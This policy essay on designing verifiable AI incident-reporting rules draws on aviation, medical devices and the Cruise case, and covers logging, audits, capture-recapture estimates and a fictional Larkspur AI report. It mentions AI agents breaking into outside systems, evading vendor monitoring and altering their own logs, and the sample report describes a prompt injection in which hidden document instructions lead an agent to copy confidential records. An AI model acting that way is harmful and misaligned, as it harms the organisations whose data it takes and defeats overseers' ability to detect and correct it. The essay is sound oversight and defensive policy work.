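On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi hit her, stopped, then dragged her about six metres while trying to pull over. Cruise staff knew about the dragging by the next morning, but the report the company sent to NHTSA that day did not mention it.

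California's motor vehicle department suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said Cruise had shown its officials a video that ended when the taxi first stopped, and that it had learned of the dragging from another government agency. Cruise maintained it had played the whole video. A law firm that Cruise hired blamed poor leadership and bad judgement, and did not find that staff had set out to mislead regulators. But in a later agreement with federal prosecutors, Cruise admitted filing a false report to influence an investigation.

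Cruise paid a $1.5 million penalty to NHTSA, a $500,000 criminal fine and a $112,500 state penalty. These sums were small for its owner, General Motors. Losing its California permits did far more damage, because Cruise could no longer run driverless cars there and soon stopped running them in the rest of the country. General Motors gave up the robotaxi business in December 2024, though cost and competition also contributed.

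A tally of crash reports would have counted this report as filed on time, despite the omission. The omission came to light because more than one agency had investigated the crash and they compared what they knew. A single case cannot establish that the penalties have made other companies more honest.

| | ASRS | EU aviation rules | FDA device reports | NHTSA crash order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Any actual or potential safety problem | Listed events; others voluntary | Death, serious injury or dangerous malfunction | Crash above a set severity with the system recently in use |
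| Reporter | Anyone, mostly pilots | Aviation staff and their employers | Manufacturers, importers and hospitals | Carmakers and operators |
| Recipient | NASA | Employer or national authority, then the EU database | FDA; hospitals also tell the manufacturer | NHTSA |
| Protection | Names removed, limited immunity | No punishment for honest mistakes | A report is not an admission of fault | Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold business secrets |
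| Penalty for not reporting | None | Set nationally | Warning letters and fines | Daily fines |
| Publication | Selected reports without names | Combined figures | Individual reports and summaries | Crash data with some details removed |
| Evidence on completeness | No known rate | More reports, no known rate | Under 1% of hospital problems in 1986; 9% of recent reports sent more than six months after the manufacturer learned of the event | Depends on what each company's cars transmit |

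### Comparing nine industries

Wei and Heim examined incident reporting in nine US industries, including nuclear power, pesticides, dams and railways, to see what might suit general-purpose AI. They compared the systems on seven features: the aim, who reports to whom, the type of incident, how close an event must come to causing harm, whether reporting is compulsory, whether reporters are anonymous, and what the recipient does after receiving a report. Their study covers harm by AI to people's safety and rights but excludes attacks on AI systems by outsiders. It therefore applies more directly to an agent that breaks into a government portal than to a prompt injection that steals a customer's files.

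Research on incident reporting has found that few systems both help an industry learn and hold companies accountable. A company that expects a fine will not volunteer its mistakes, so aviation has separate systems for the two purposes. The research also emphasises near misses. In one hospital study, fewer than 1% of reported safety incidents caused major harm and 82% caused none. A rule limited to major harm, like much of the AI Act's definition, would have missed more than 99% of those reports.

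The US railway regulator tried to copy ASRS with a confidential system in which NASA also receives the reports. Only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later withdrew because they thought it ineffective. Confidentiality and an independent recipient were evidently not enough for the system to succeed. One likely reason is that pilots can report to NASA without asking their airline, whereas railway staff can use their system only if their employer takes part. Nobody has tested this explanation. Nor has anyone established which feature of ASRS attracts the most reports, because the FAA introduced independence, confidentiality and immunity within about a year of one another.

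Gailmard, Spence and colleagues also draw on health care and transport in *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns*. They argue that broad or vague duties can discourage reporting or give the recipient too much poor data. They favour initially requiring reports only for narrowly defined, severe events and keeping other reports voluntary. This is a reasonable inference from other industries, but no AI reporting system has tested it.

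### How far the results carry over to AI

When a pilot reports her own mistake, the worst consequence is usually a penalty that the FAA can waive. An AI vendor that reports an incident with its own product mostly risks lawsuits and lost customers, which no regulator can waive. Immunity also gives a vendor no incentive to report where no law punishes it for what its AI agent did.

An engineer at the vendor is more like a pilot, since she may have caused the incident and may fear for her job. But any punishment would come from her employer, so she would need protection from the company as well as the regulator.

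Removing names from reports works in aviation because thousands of crews fly similar aircraft on similar routes. But only a few companies train the most capable AI models. If a confidential database described an agent that had left thousands of posts on a dormant German wiki, most people in the AI industry would know whose it was. Wei and Heim add that competition already makes AI companies reluctant to share data, and that the industry has almost no labour unions, which help run some aviation programmes.

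Unlike crashes and bird strikes, many AI failures leave no physical evidence, and few victims of the 2026 agent break-ins are known to have noticed them on their own. Medical devices are a closer parallel than aircraft. When a patient gets worse, a doctor may blame the illness rather than the pump, just as a company may blame a careless employee for a leak that its AI assistant caused. This comparison suggests that AI vendors' reports are more likely to resemble the incomplete device data than the 91% figure for bird strikes.

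Users may also report problems to the wrong company. In a European survey that Wei and Heim cite, 81% of consumers who had reported a faulty product told the shop or service provider, 26% told the manufacturer and 10% told a government agency. A complaint about an AI product may likewise reach the seller but not the company that made the model.

Aviation investigators can also reconstruct events in a way that AI investigators often can't. Before the Washington collision, the controller told the helicopter crew that the airliner was "circling" to another runway. Homendy (2026) explains in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that the helicopter's voice recorder did not pick up the word "circling", so investigators knew the crew had never received it.

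AI agents have no standard recorder of this kind. Pustozerova and colleagues point out that an agent combines tools, data and other agents as it works, so it may fail under conditions that never existed during testing. Unless the vendor logged what the agent read and did at the time, even an honest report may be impossible to check.

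## Designing a reporting regime whose data can be checked

A vendor can fail to notice an incident, fail to recognise it as one, withhold it or report it late, and no single rule prevents all four. In the invented example of a vendor with 200 incidents, ending deliberate withholding still left 140 unreported. A regime therefore needs rules about what vendors look for as well as what they report, and a way for outsiders to test whether the reports are complete.

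### Which events to report

The EU AI Act and California's SB 53 mostly require a report only after harm, so an attacker can take over an agent without anyone having to report it. A regulator could instead list events that an engineer can recognise from the logs:

- an agent enters another organisation's system, or takes its data, without permission
- an attacker takes control of an agent, or steals model weights, customers' data or stored passwords
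- an agent disables or evades its vendor's monitoring.

Staff can apply this test before anyone knows who was harmed, so they misfile fewer incidents. However, the drafters of a list will forget something. *Trump AI directive sparks questions* (Gold, October 2026) reported that an Anthropic model under test had submitted visa applications, according to a State Department spokesman. The episode prompted the first action by the White House's AI task force, but it might not match any event on the list above. It would be safer to keep harm as a second trigger and add a general clause for an agent's unauthorised actions towards an outside organisation. Bommasani and colleagues recommend criteria broad enough to cover unforeseen risks but specific enough to keep the data usable.

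Broad triggers seem unlikely to produce the flood of trivial reports that critics usually predict, at least for break-ins, since Anthropic found only four in about 481 million records. Failed attempts are probably much more common. Vendors could report those as quarterly totals by type, with an individual report for the first attempt of each new type. The regulator would have to publish the totals to avoid repeating the FDA's mistake with surgical staplers.

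Someone also has to read the reports. Bommasani and colleagues cite an estimate that CISA's planned mandatory cyber reporting system will cost billions of dollars over ten years, though they expect the benefits to be far greater. An AI regulator would receive fewer reports, but it would need staff who can interpret an agent's logs.

### Logs and searches

The law should require vendors to keep logs, monitor their systems and search for incidents, and should treat a vendor that neglects these duties as aware of what it should have found. Otherwise, vendors could gain by failing to look. The reporting period should start when any employee or contractor sees evidence of an incident.

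Pustozerova and colleagues note that the EU's six-month logging rule does not specify fields for an agent's tool calls, changes to its memory or tasks it hands to other agents. They drew on 23 experts to list what investigators need, including the data an agent read and wrote, the tools it used, the identity it acted under and the chain of people or agents that gave it the task. The list also separates the autonomy an agent was designed to have from the autonomy it exercised. These can differ if, for example, a vendor designs an agent to ask before every purchase and a customer turns that setting off.

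Six months is too short a time to keep records, because Anthropic took at least that long to find its January 2026 break-in. Two years would leave a reasonable margin. Keeping full records of every conversation for that long would be expensive and bad for privacy, so the longer period could apply only to agents that can reach outside systems or use stored passwords.

A compromised agent may also alter its own logs, so vendors should store a copy that the agent cannot change. They could also send an outside body a daily digital fingerprint, a short code calculated from the log file. If anyone later changed the file, its fingerprint would no longer match the one the vendor sent. The outside body would not need to see the file's contents.

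When a new kind of incident occurs at one vendor, others with similar agents should have to search their old logs and report what they searched. Anthropic did this voluntarily after OpenAI's Hugging Face announcement. A report of "no incidents found" is almost worthless unless it states which logs the vendor searched.

These duties burden small firms most. Bommasani and colleagues argue that reporting costs a company little because it pays only when something goes wrong, and regulators can ask for less documentation in minor cases. But logging costs money every day. The logging requirement should depend on what the agent can do rather than on the firm's size, since a five-person start-up whose agent holds customers' bank passwords can cause serious damage. If its model supplier already keeps the logs, the start-up could meet much of the requirement by contract.

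### A private notice, then a public account

A two-stage rule could combine the speed of a confidential notice with the reach of publication. The vendor would notify the authority and any affected organisation or customer within 72 hours. It would publish an account of the incident within 90 days of that notice, and could correct both the notice and the account without penalty as it learned more.

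The vendor should tell the victim's security team directly what happened on the victim's systems, so that the victim's right to know does not depend on the authority passing on a warning. The vendor should label the message as an incident report so that staff do not treat it as a vulnerability report, as Services Australia did. The victim might not want to be named publicly, so the vendor could give the name to the authority and leave it out of the public account.

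Incident reports can expose confidential information. Pustozerova and colleagues warn that someone might attack a company just to force such information into a report. Publishing only totals reduces this risk but does not remove it. If a regulator announced five incidents of one type and a competitor had submitted four false reports of that type, the competitor would know that exactly one was real. Pustozerova and colleagues suggest releasing different amounts of detail to the public, to researchers trying to reproduce an incident and to courts. For standardised reports, they favour broad categories over free text, so that a rare combination of details does not identify anyone.

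That would be too restrictive for the public account. Other vendors would not have learned from a category such as "unauthorised access" that OpenAI's agents had used a software store as a message board. The public account should therefore name the vendor and include a short narrative, but leave out the attack text, personal data and, if the victim prefers, the victim's name.

### Announcing fixed flaws by default

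Vendors now largely choose which fixes to announce. A regulator could instead make disclosure the default. Once a fix is available, the vendor would have 30 days to publish a security advisory and a CVE record, whether the product is installed or hosted and whether an employee or an outsider found the flaw. The vendor could ask an authority for more time, but every extension would have an end date. This would work better than requiring notices only for critical flaws, as Microsoft promises for its cloud services, because that narrower rule would let vendors decide what is critical and would still have left Copilot's missing log entries unannounced.

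A notice for a hosted service should state the dates when customers were exposed, what they should check, and whether the vendor's logs show that anyone exploited the flaw. Minor fixes that only tighten existing protections could go into a monthly list instead of separate advisories.

The concern about helping attackers is strongest when several products share a flaw. Bommasani and colleagues note that a jailbreak for one language model often works on others. They would give anyone able to fix a specific flaw a warning before wider publication, but they reject secrecy as a general defence. A coordinator such as CERT/CC could pass on the warning during the 30 days, and the advisory can omit the attack text.

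### Counting use as well as incidents

*A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen et al., 2026) recommends separating a product's failure rate from how much people use it by starting with a question that specifies who is at risk, what exposes them, which events to count and over what period. A regulator might ask, "Among agent runs with internet access and a stored password, how many led to unauthorised access each quarter?"

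Suppose a vendor reports 12 such incidents in three million exposed runs, then 18 in nine million the next quarter. The count rises by half, but the rate falls from four per million to two. Mengesha and colleagues would class this trend as "mitigating", because exposure is growing while harm per exposure is falling. If the rate had risen too, they would class the trend as "escalating" and call for an urgent response.

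The regulator also has to specify the unit in which vendors count incidents. Lemieux and Abouzeid define an incident as one departure from a rule by an agent or a coordinated group, and distinguish it from an evaluation run and a single action. AISI recorded 19 unauthorised actions in ten runs, so a vendor with the same results could report 19 or ten unless the form specified which to use. Each report should also name the product and model version, because a rate averaged over several models can hide a much worse rate for one of them.

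Vendors may object that usage figures are trade secrets. They could give the authority exact figures and publish only a range, such as "one to three million runs".

### Estimating what is missing

Even a well-designed form can't show how many incidents vendors leave out, but a method called capture–recapture can estimate the number from two lists of incidents. Biologists use it to estimate how many fish are in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then see how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. Incidents that appear on both lists correspond to the marked fish in the second catch.

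Suppose a vendor reports 40 incidents in a year. Victims and researchers find 25, and 10 incidents are on both lists. The vendor therefore reported 10 of the 25 that outsiders found, or 40%. If it also reported 40% of all its incidents, the total is

40 × 25 / 10 = 100

The two lists contain 55 different incidents, so about 45 are on neither. With lists this short, the 95% range for the total is roughly 70 to 150 incidents from chance alone, which means a reporting rate between 27% and 57%.

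The estimate depends on several assumptions. Both lists must cover the same period and use the same definition of an incident. The analyst must correctly match incidents across the lists, since overlooking two of the ten matches would raise the estimate to 125. An incident's presence on one list must not affect its chance of being on the other. On at least one list, every incident must have had the same chance of appearing.

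The last two assumptions usually fail, because some incidents are easier for everyone to see. Both lists are likely to include an incident in which an agent takes down a public website, but they may both miss one in which an agent quietly copies a file. The invented figures below produce the same lists as before.

| | Visible incidents | Hidden incidents | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occurred | 50 | 200 | 250 |
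| Reported by the vendor | 20 | 20 | 40 |
| Found by outsiders | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| On both lists | 10 | 0 | 10 |

The formula still gives 100, but 250 incidents occurred and the vendor reported only 16% of them. Lists that favour visible cases overlap too much, so the estimate is too low and the vendor looks more honest than it is. The estimate can also be too high if a vendor leaves out incidents because outsiders have already published them. In most cases, a regulator should still treat the estimate as a likely minimum.

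### News databases as the second list

The AI Incident Database and the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor are the obvious candidates for an outside list. Anyone can submit incidents to the AI Incident Database, and editors review the submissions, while the OECD uses a machine learning model to find incidents in the news. Mengesha and colleagues treat both as lower bounds on harm, because the two databases rely on news reports and favour dramatic events covered in English. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents and companies' disclosures, adds that such databases over-represent large companies from English-speaking countries.

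Matching entries is also difficult. *Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development* (2025) found that the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar collection, use different data fields. AIAAIC also includes controversies, which need not involve an incident. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (2024) reviewed more than 750 incidents and concluded that some uncertainty about causes, severity and technical details is unavoidable. One entry may describe a single event or hundreds. The OECD monitor also lists hazards, such as the Claude Code sandbox flaw, which nobody is known to have exploited.

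The biggest problem with estimating security incidents this way is that journalists often learn of them from the vendor. Suppose eight of the ten matches in the example were on the outsiders' list only because the vendor had announced them. Without those eight, the list would have 17 incidents and two matches, and the estimate would rise from 100 to 340. The new estimate would also be very uncertain because it would be based on only two matches.

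Neither database can therefore provide a reliable second list of agent break-ins or data leaks. They can still flag possible omissions, and a vendor should have to explain any incident that appears in either database but not in its own reports.

Victims' reports, and traces like those Transluce collected, would make a better list. Insurance claims could provide another. Trout and colleagues propose that insurers build a shared incident database from public information and policyholders' private data. The database would overrepresent expensive incidents, but those don't always make the news. With three lists, analysts could also check whether some overlap more than chance would predict.

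### Auditors, log samples and whistleblowers

An auditor with access to a vendor's records can draw a random sample, which avoids the bias towards visible cases. Suppose the vendor closed 2,000 security alerts last year without reporting them. The auditor reviews 200 and finds four that the vendor should have reported. That is 2% of the sample, so the 2,000 alerts probably include about 40 that should have been reported, with a 95% range of roughly 11 to 100. This kind of audit tests whether staff recognised and reported what they saw.

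Checking a vendor's alerts does not show how many incidents its monitoring misses, because an unnoticed incident raises no alert. Reading random runs is a poor way to find these incidents when they are rare. Six of the 141,006 runs in Anthropic's first search led to a break-in, and an auditor who read 10,000 of those runs at random would have had about a 64% chance of finding none of the six. A better test is to stage harmless break-ins in a closed environment and count how many the vendor's monitoring catches.

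The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, includes outside auditors. Mascellino (2026) describes its four layers in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*:

- controls on models during training and deployment
- an internal team that checks those controls
- an independent external auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives their reports.

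Stan (2026) reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that each company agreed to hire its auditor by 31 December 2026 and to aim for a board committee meeting by 31 January 2027. The pledges are voluntary and include no deadline for the auditors to finish.

The auditors will assess whether the controls work, which could improve detection. But an auditor could approve a vendor's monitoring without checking whether the vendor reported what it detected. Rereading a sample of closed alerts and publishing the error rate would test for this.

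Vendors may also end up controlling the checks. Under the Accord, each company hires its own auditor, and the signatories agreed to set standards together. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "police yourselves". Bommasani and colleagues distinguish contractors, whom the vendor hires, from independent third parties, who have no commercial ties to it. The Accord's auditors look more like contractors. A regulator could reduce the conflict of interest by assigning auditors, paying them from a levy on all vendors and changing them every few years.

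An independent auditor sees only the records that exist, but an employee may know about a deleted log or an instruction not to write something down. Bommasani and colleagues found that existing whistleblower laws tend to be stronger for public employees than for private ones, and that many cover only violations of the law. This gap is serious as long as some agent break-ins fall outside every reporting duty, because a person who reveals one may not be exposing anything illegal. Event-based reporting triggers would therefore protect whistleblowers as well as improve the data.

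SB 53, which California passed a few months after that analysis, prohibits developers of the most capable models from retaliating against certain employees who report concerns. To be protected, an employee must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law's transparency rules or poses a specific and substantial danger through a catastrophic risk. The employee's job must also be to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents, so an engineer who happened to notice a break-in might not qualify. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel. In the EU, the AI Act extends the bloc's whistleblower rules to people who report breaches of the Act.

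Protection should also cover contractors. Staff at Irregular, which supplied Anthropic's test environments, could have been the first to notice the open internet connection. Bommasani and colleagues caution that wider coverage costs more because companies may need extra reporting channels.

### Making an honest report safer than silence

In October 2026, the White House task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). The same week, companies that had reported incidents faced legal demands from another part of the government.

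On 14 October, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, demanded documents about safety incidents from OpenAI and Anthropic, as first reported in *The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026). The demands are a type of subpoena used to gather evidence before a possible lawsuit. Each is more than 50 pages long and also covers safeguards, marketing and privacy policies, according to Axios' source, as summarised in *FTC Subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic, Axios Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). OpenAI promised to "engage constructively", according to *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic over rogue AI safety incidents* (Stanciuc, 2026). On 26 October, the day Anthropic was pitching its shares to investors, the FTC demanded testimony from the company's executives, according to *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding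 AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026).

Both companies had published detailed accounts of their agents' break-ins, so the FTC's investigation might lead executives at other vendors to conclude that publishing less is safer. The FTC still has good reasons to investigate. If a vendor advertised safeguards it did not have, a voluntary incident report should not excuse the false advertising. The agency has also said that its investigation covers other AI companies, so publishing may not be what attracted its attention. Its power to demand internal documents also makes hidden incidents more likely to come out, so a smaller fine is enough to deter concealment.

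A regulator can protect the report without protecting the conduct it describes. Courts and enforcement agencies could not use a prompt, honest report, or its drafts, as evidence against the vendor. They could still obtain the logs and contracts, so victims could seek compensation. The vendor would lose the protection if it reported late without good reason or knowingly left out something important, as Cruise did. The heaviest fines would be for concealment and destroying logs.

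US law already contains a similar rule. Under the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022, courts may not admit as evidence the reports that companies must send to CISA, or documents created solely to prepare them. The Act also generally prevents governments from basing enforcement on information they obtained only from such a report. However, the Act covers attacks on the reporting company, so many AI incidents would fall outside it, and its reporting duties do not take effect until CISA's final rule does.

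The main argument against protection is that vendors could keep damaging facts out of court by putting them in a report. Limiting the protection to the report itself prevents this, because the same facts in a log or an email would still be available as evidence.

### Three sets of proposals

The California report, the proposal for agent incidents and the White House Accord each supply a different part of a regime.

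| | Bommasani and colleagues | Pustozerova and colleagues | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main contribution | A government system for collecting and sharing reports | A list of what to record about an agent | Internal and external checks on controls |
| Trigger | Harm or other unintended outcomes, with details left to the regulator | An attack that compromises an agent | No reporting trigger |
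| Who receives the information | Relevant agencies; anonymised findings could go to industry | The public, researchers and courts, at different levels of detail | A committee of the company's board |
| Way of checking | Outside evaluators and whistleblowers | Tamper-resistant logs | An auditor the company hires |
| Main gap | No detailed duty to search old logs | No decision on which fields should be compulsory | No public findings and no legal force |

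Bommasani and colleagues acknowledge that companies and individuals often fail to report even when reporting is compulsory, and suggest combining the requirement with safe harbours or other incentives. Their system would need the agent records that Pustozerova and colleagues describe. The Accord's auditors could do much of the checking if a law required them to look for unreported incidents and publish what they found.

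### A completed report

The report below describes a fictional incident at a fictional vendor, Larkspur AI. The vendor's hosted assistant, Larkspur Desk, reads documents and places orders for business customers. This is the public version, published 82 days after the first notice.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Report | Version 3, 4 June 2027. Version 1 stated that the agent had copied no data; version 2 corrected this on 19 March |
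| Product | Larkspur Desk 4.2, hosted service, running model L7 of 3 February 2027 |
| Trigger | Unauthorised access to another organisation's system |
| What happened | A document from outside the customer's company contained hidden instructions. After reading it, the agent used the customer's saved password to enter a restricted part of a supplier's ordering system and copied 212 confidential price records |
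| Known harm | Loss of confidential business information. No personal data affected; no known financial loss |
| Date of incident | 8 March 2027 |
| First seen by staff | 10 March, 09:20. An analyst closed the alert as a customer's test; a colleague reopened it on 14 March |
| First notice | Supplier, customer and authority told on 14 March at 16:00, 30 hours and 40 minutes after the 72-hour deadline |
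| Reason for delay | Mistaken classification. The authority accepted this explanation after reading the alert history |
| Autonomy | By design, the agent asks before using a password. The customer had switched this off, so no person approved the access |
| Tools and identity | Nine tools available; the agent used the document reader, browser and password store, under the customer's account |
| Chain of delegation | Customer's employee, main agent, document-reading agent |
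| Logs | Kept until 8 March 2029, with daily fingerprints held by the auditor. Fourteen minutes of messages between the two agents are missing |
| Search for similar cases | Automated search of all 2.4 million runs since 3 February; staff reviewed the 3,100 it flagged and found two failed attempts |
| Exposure | 410,000 runs combined outside documents with access to saved passwords |
| Rate | One break-in and two failed attempts in 410,000 exposed runs |
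| Outside check | Auditor read 500 random exposed runs that the search had not flagged and found no incident, which does not rule out rare cases. Monitoring caught 17 of 20 staged break-ins |
| Fix | Since 15 March, customers cannot switch off approval for passwords. In tests, the attack succeeded in 18 of 200 attempts before the change and one of 200 after it |
| Advisory and CVE record | Both published on 29 March, with the CVE tag for hosted services |
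| What customers should do | Change passwords saved in Larkspur Desk between 3 February and 15 March, and check those accounts for unfamiliar logins |
| Other vendors warned | Two, through a coordinator, on 16 March |
| Left out of the public version | Supplier's and customer's names, at their request, and the hidden instructions. The authority has all three |
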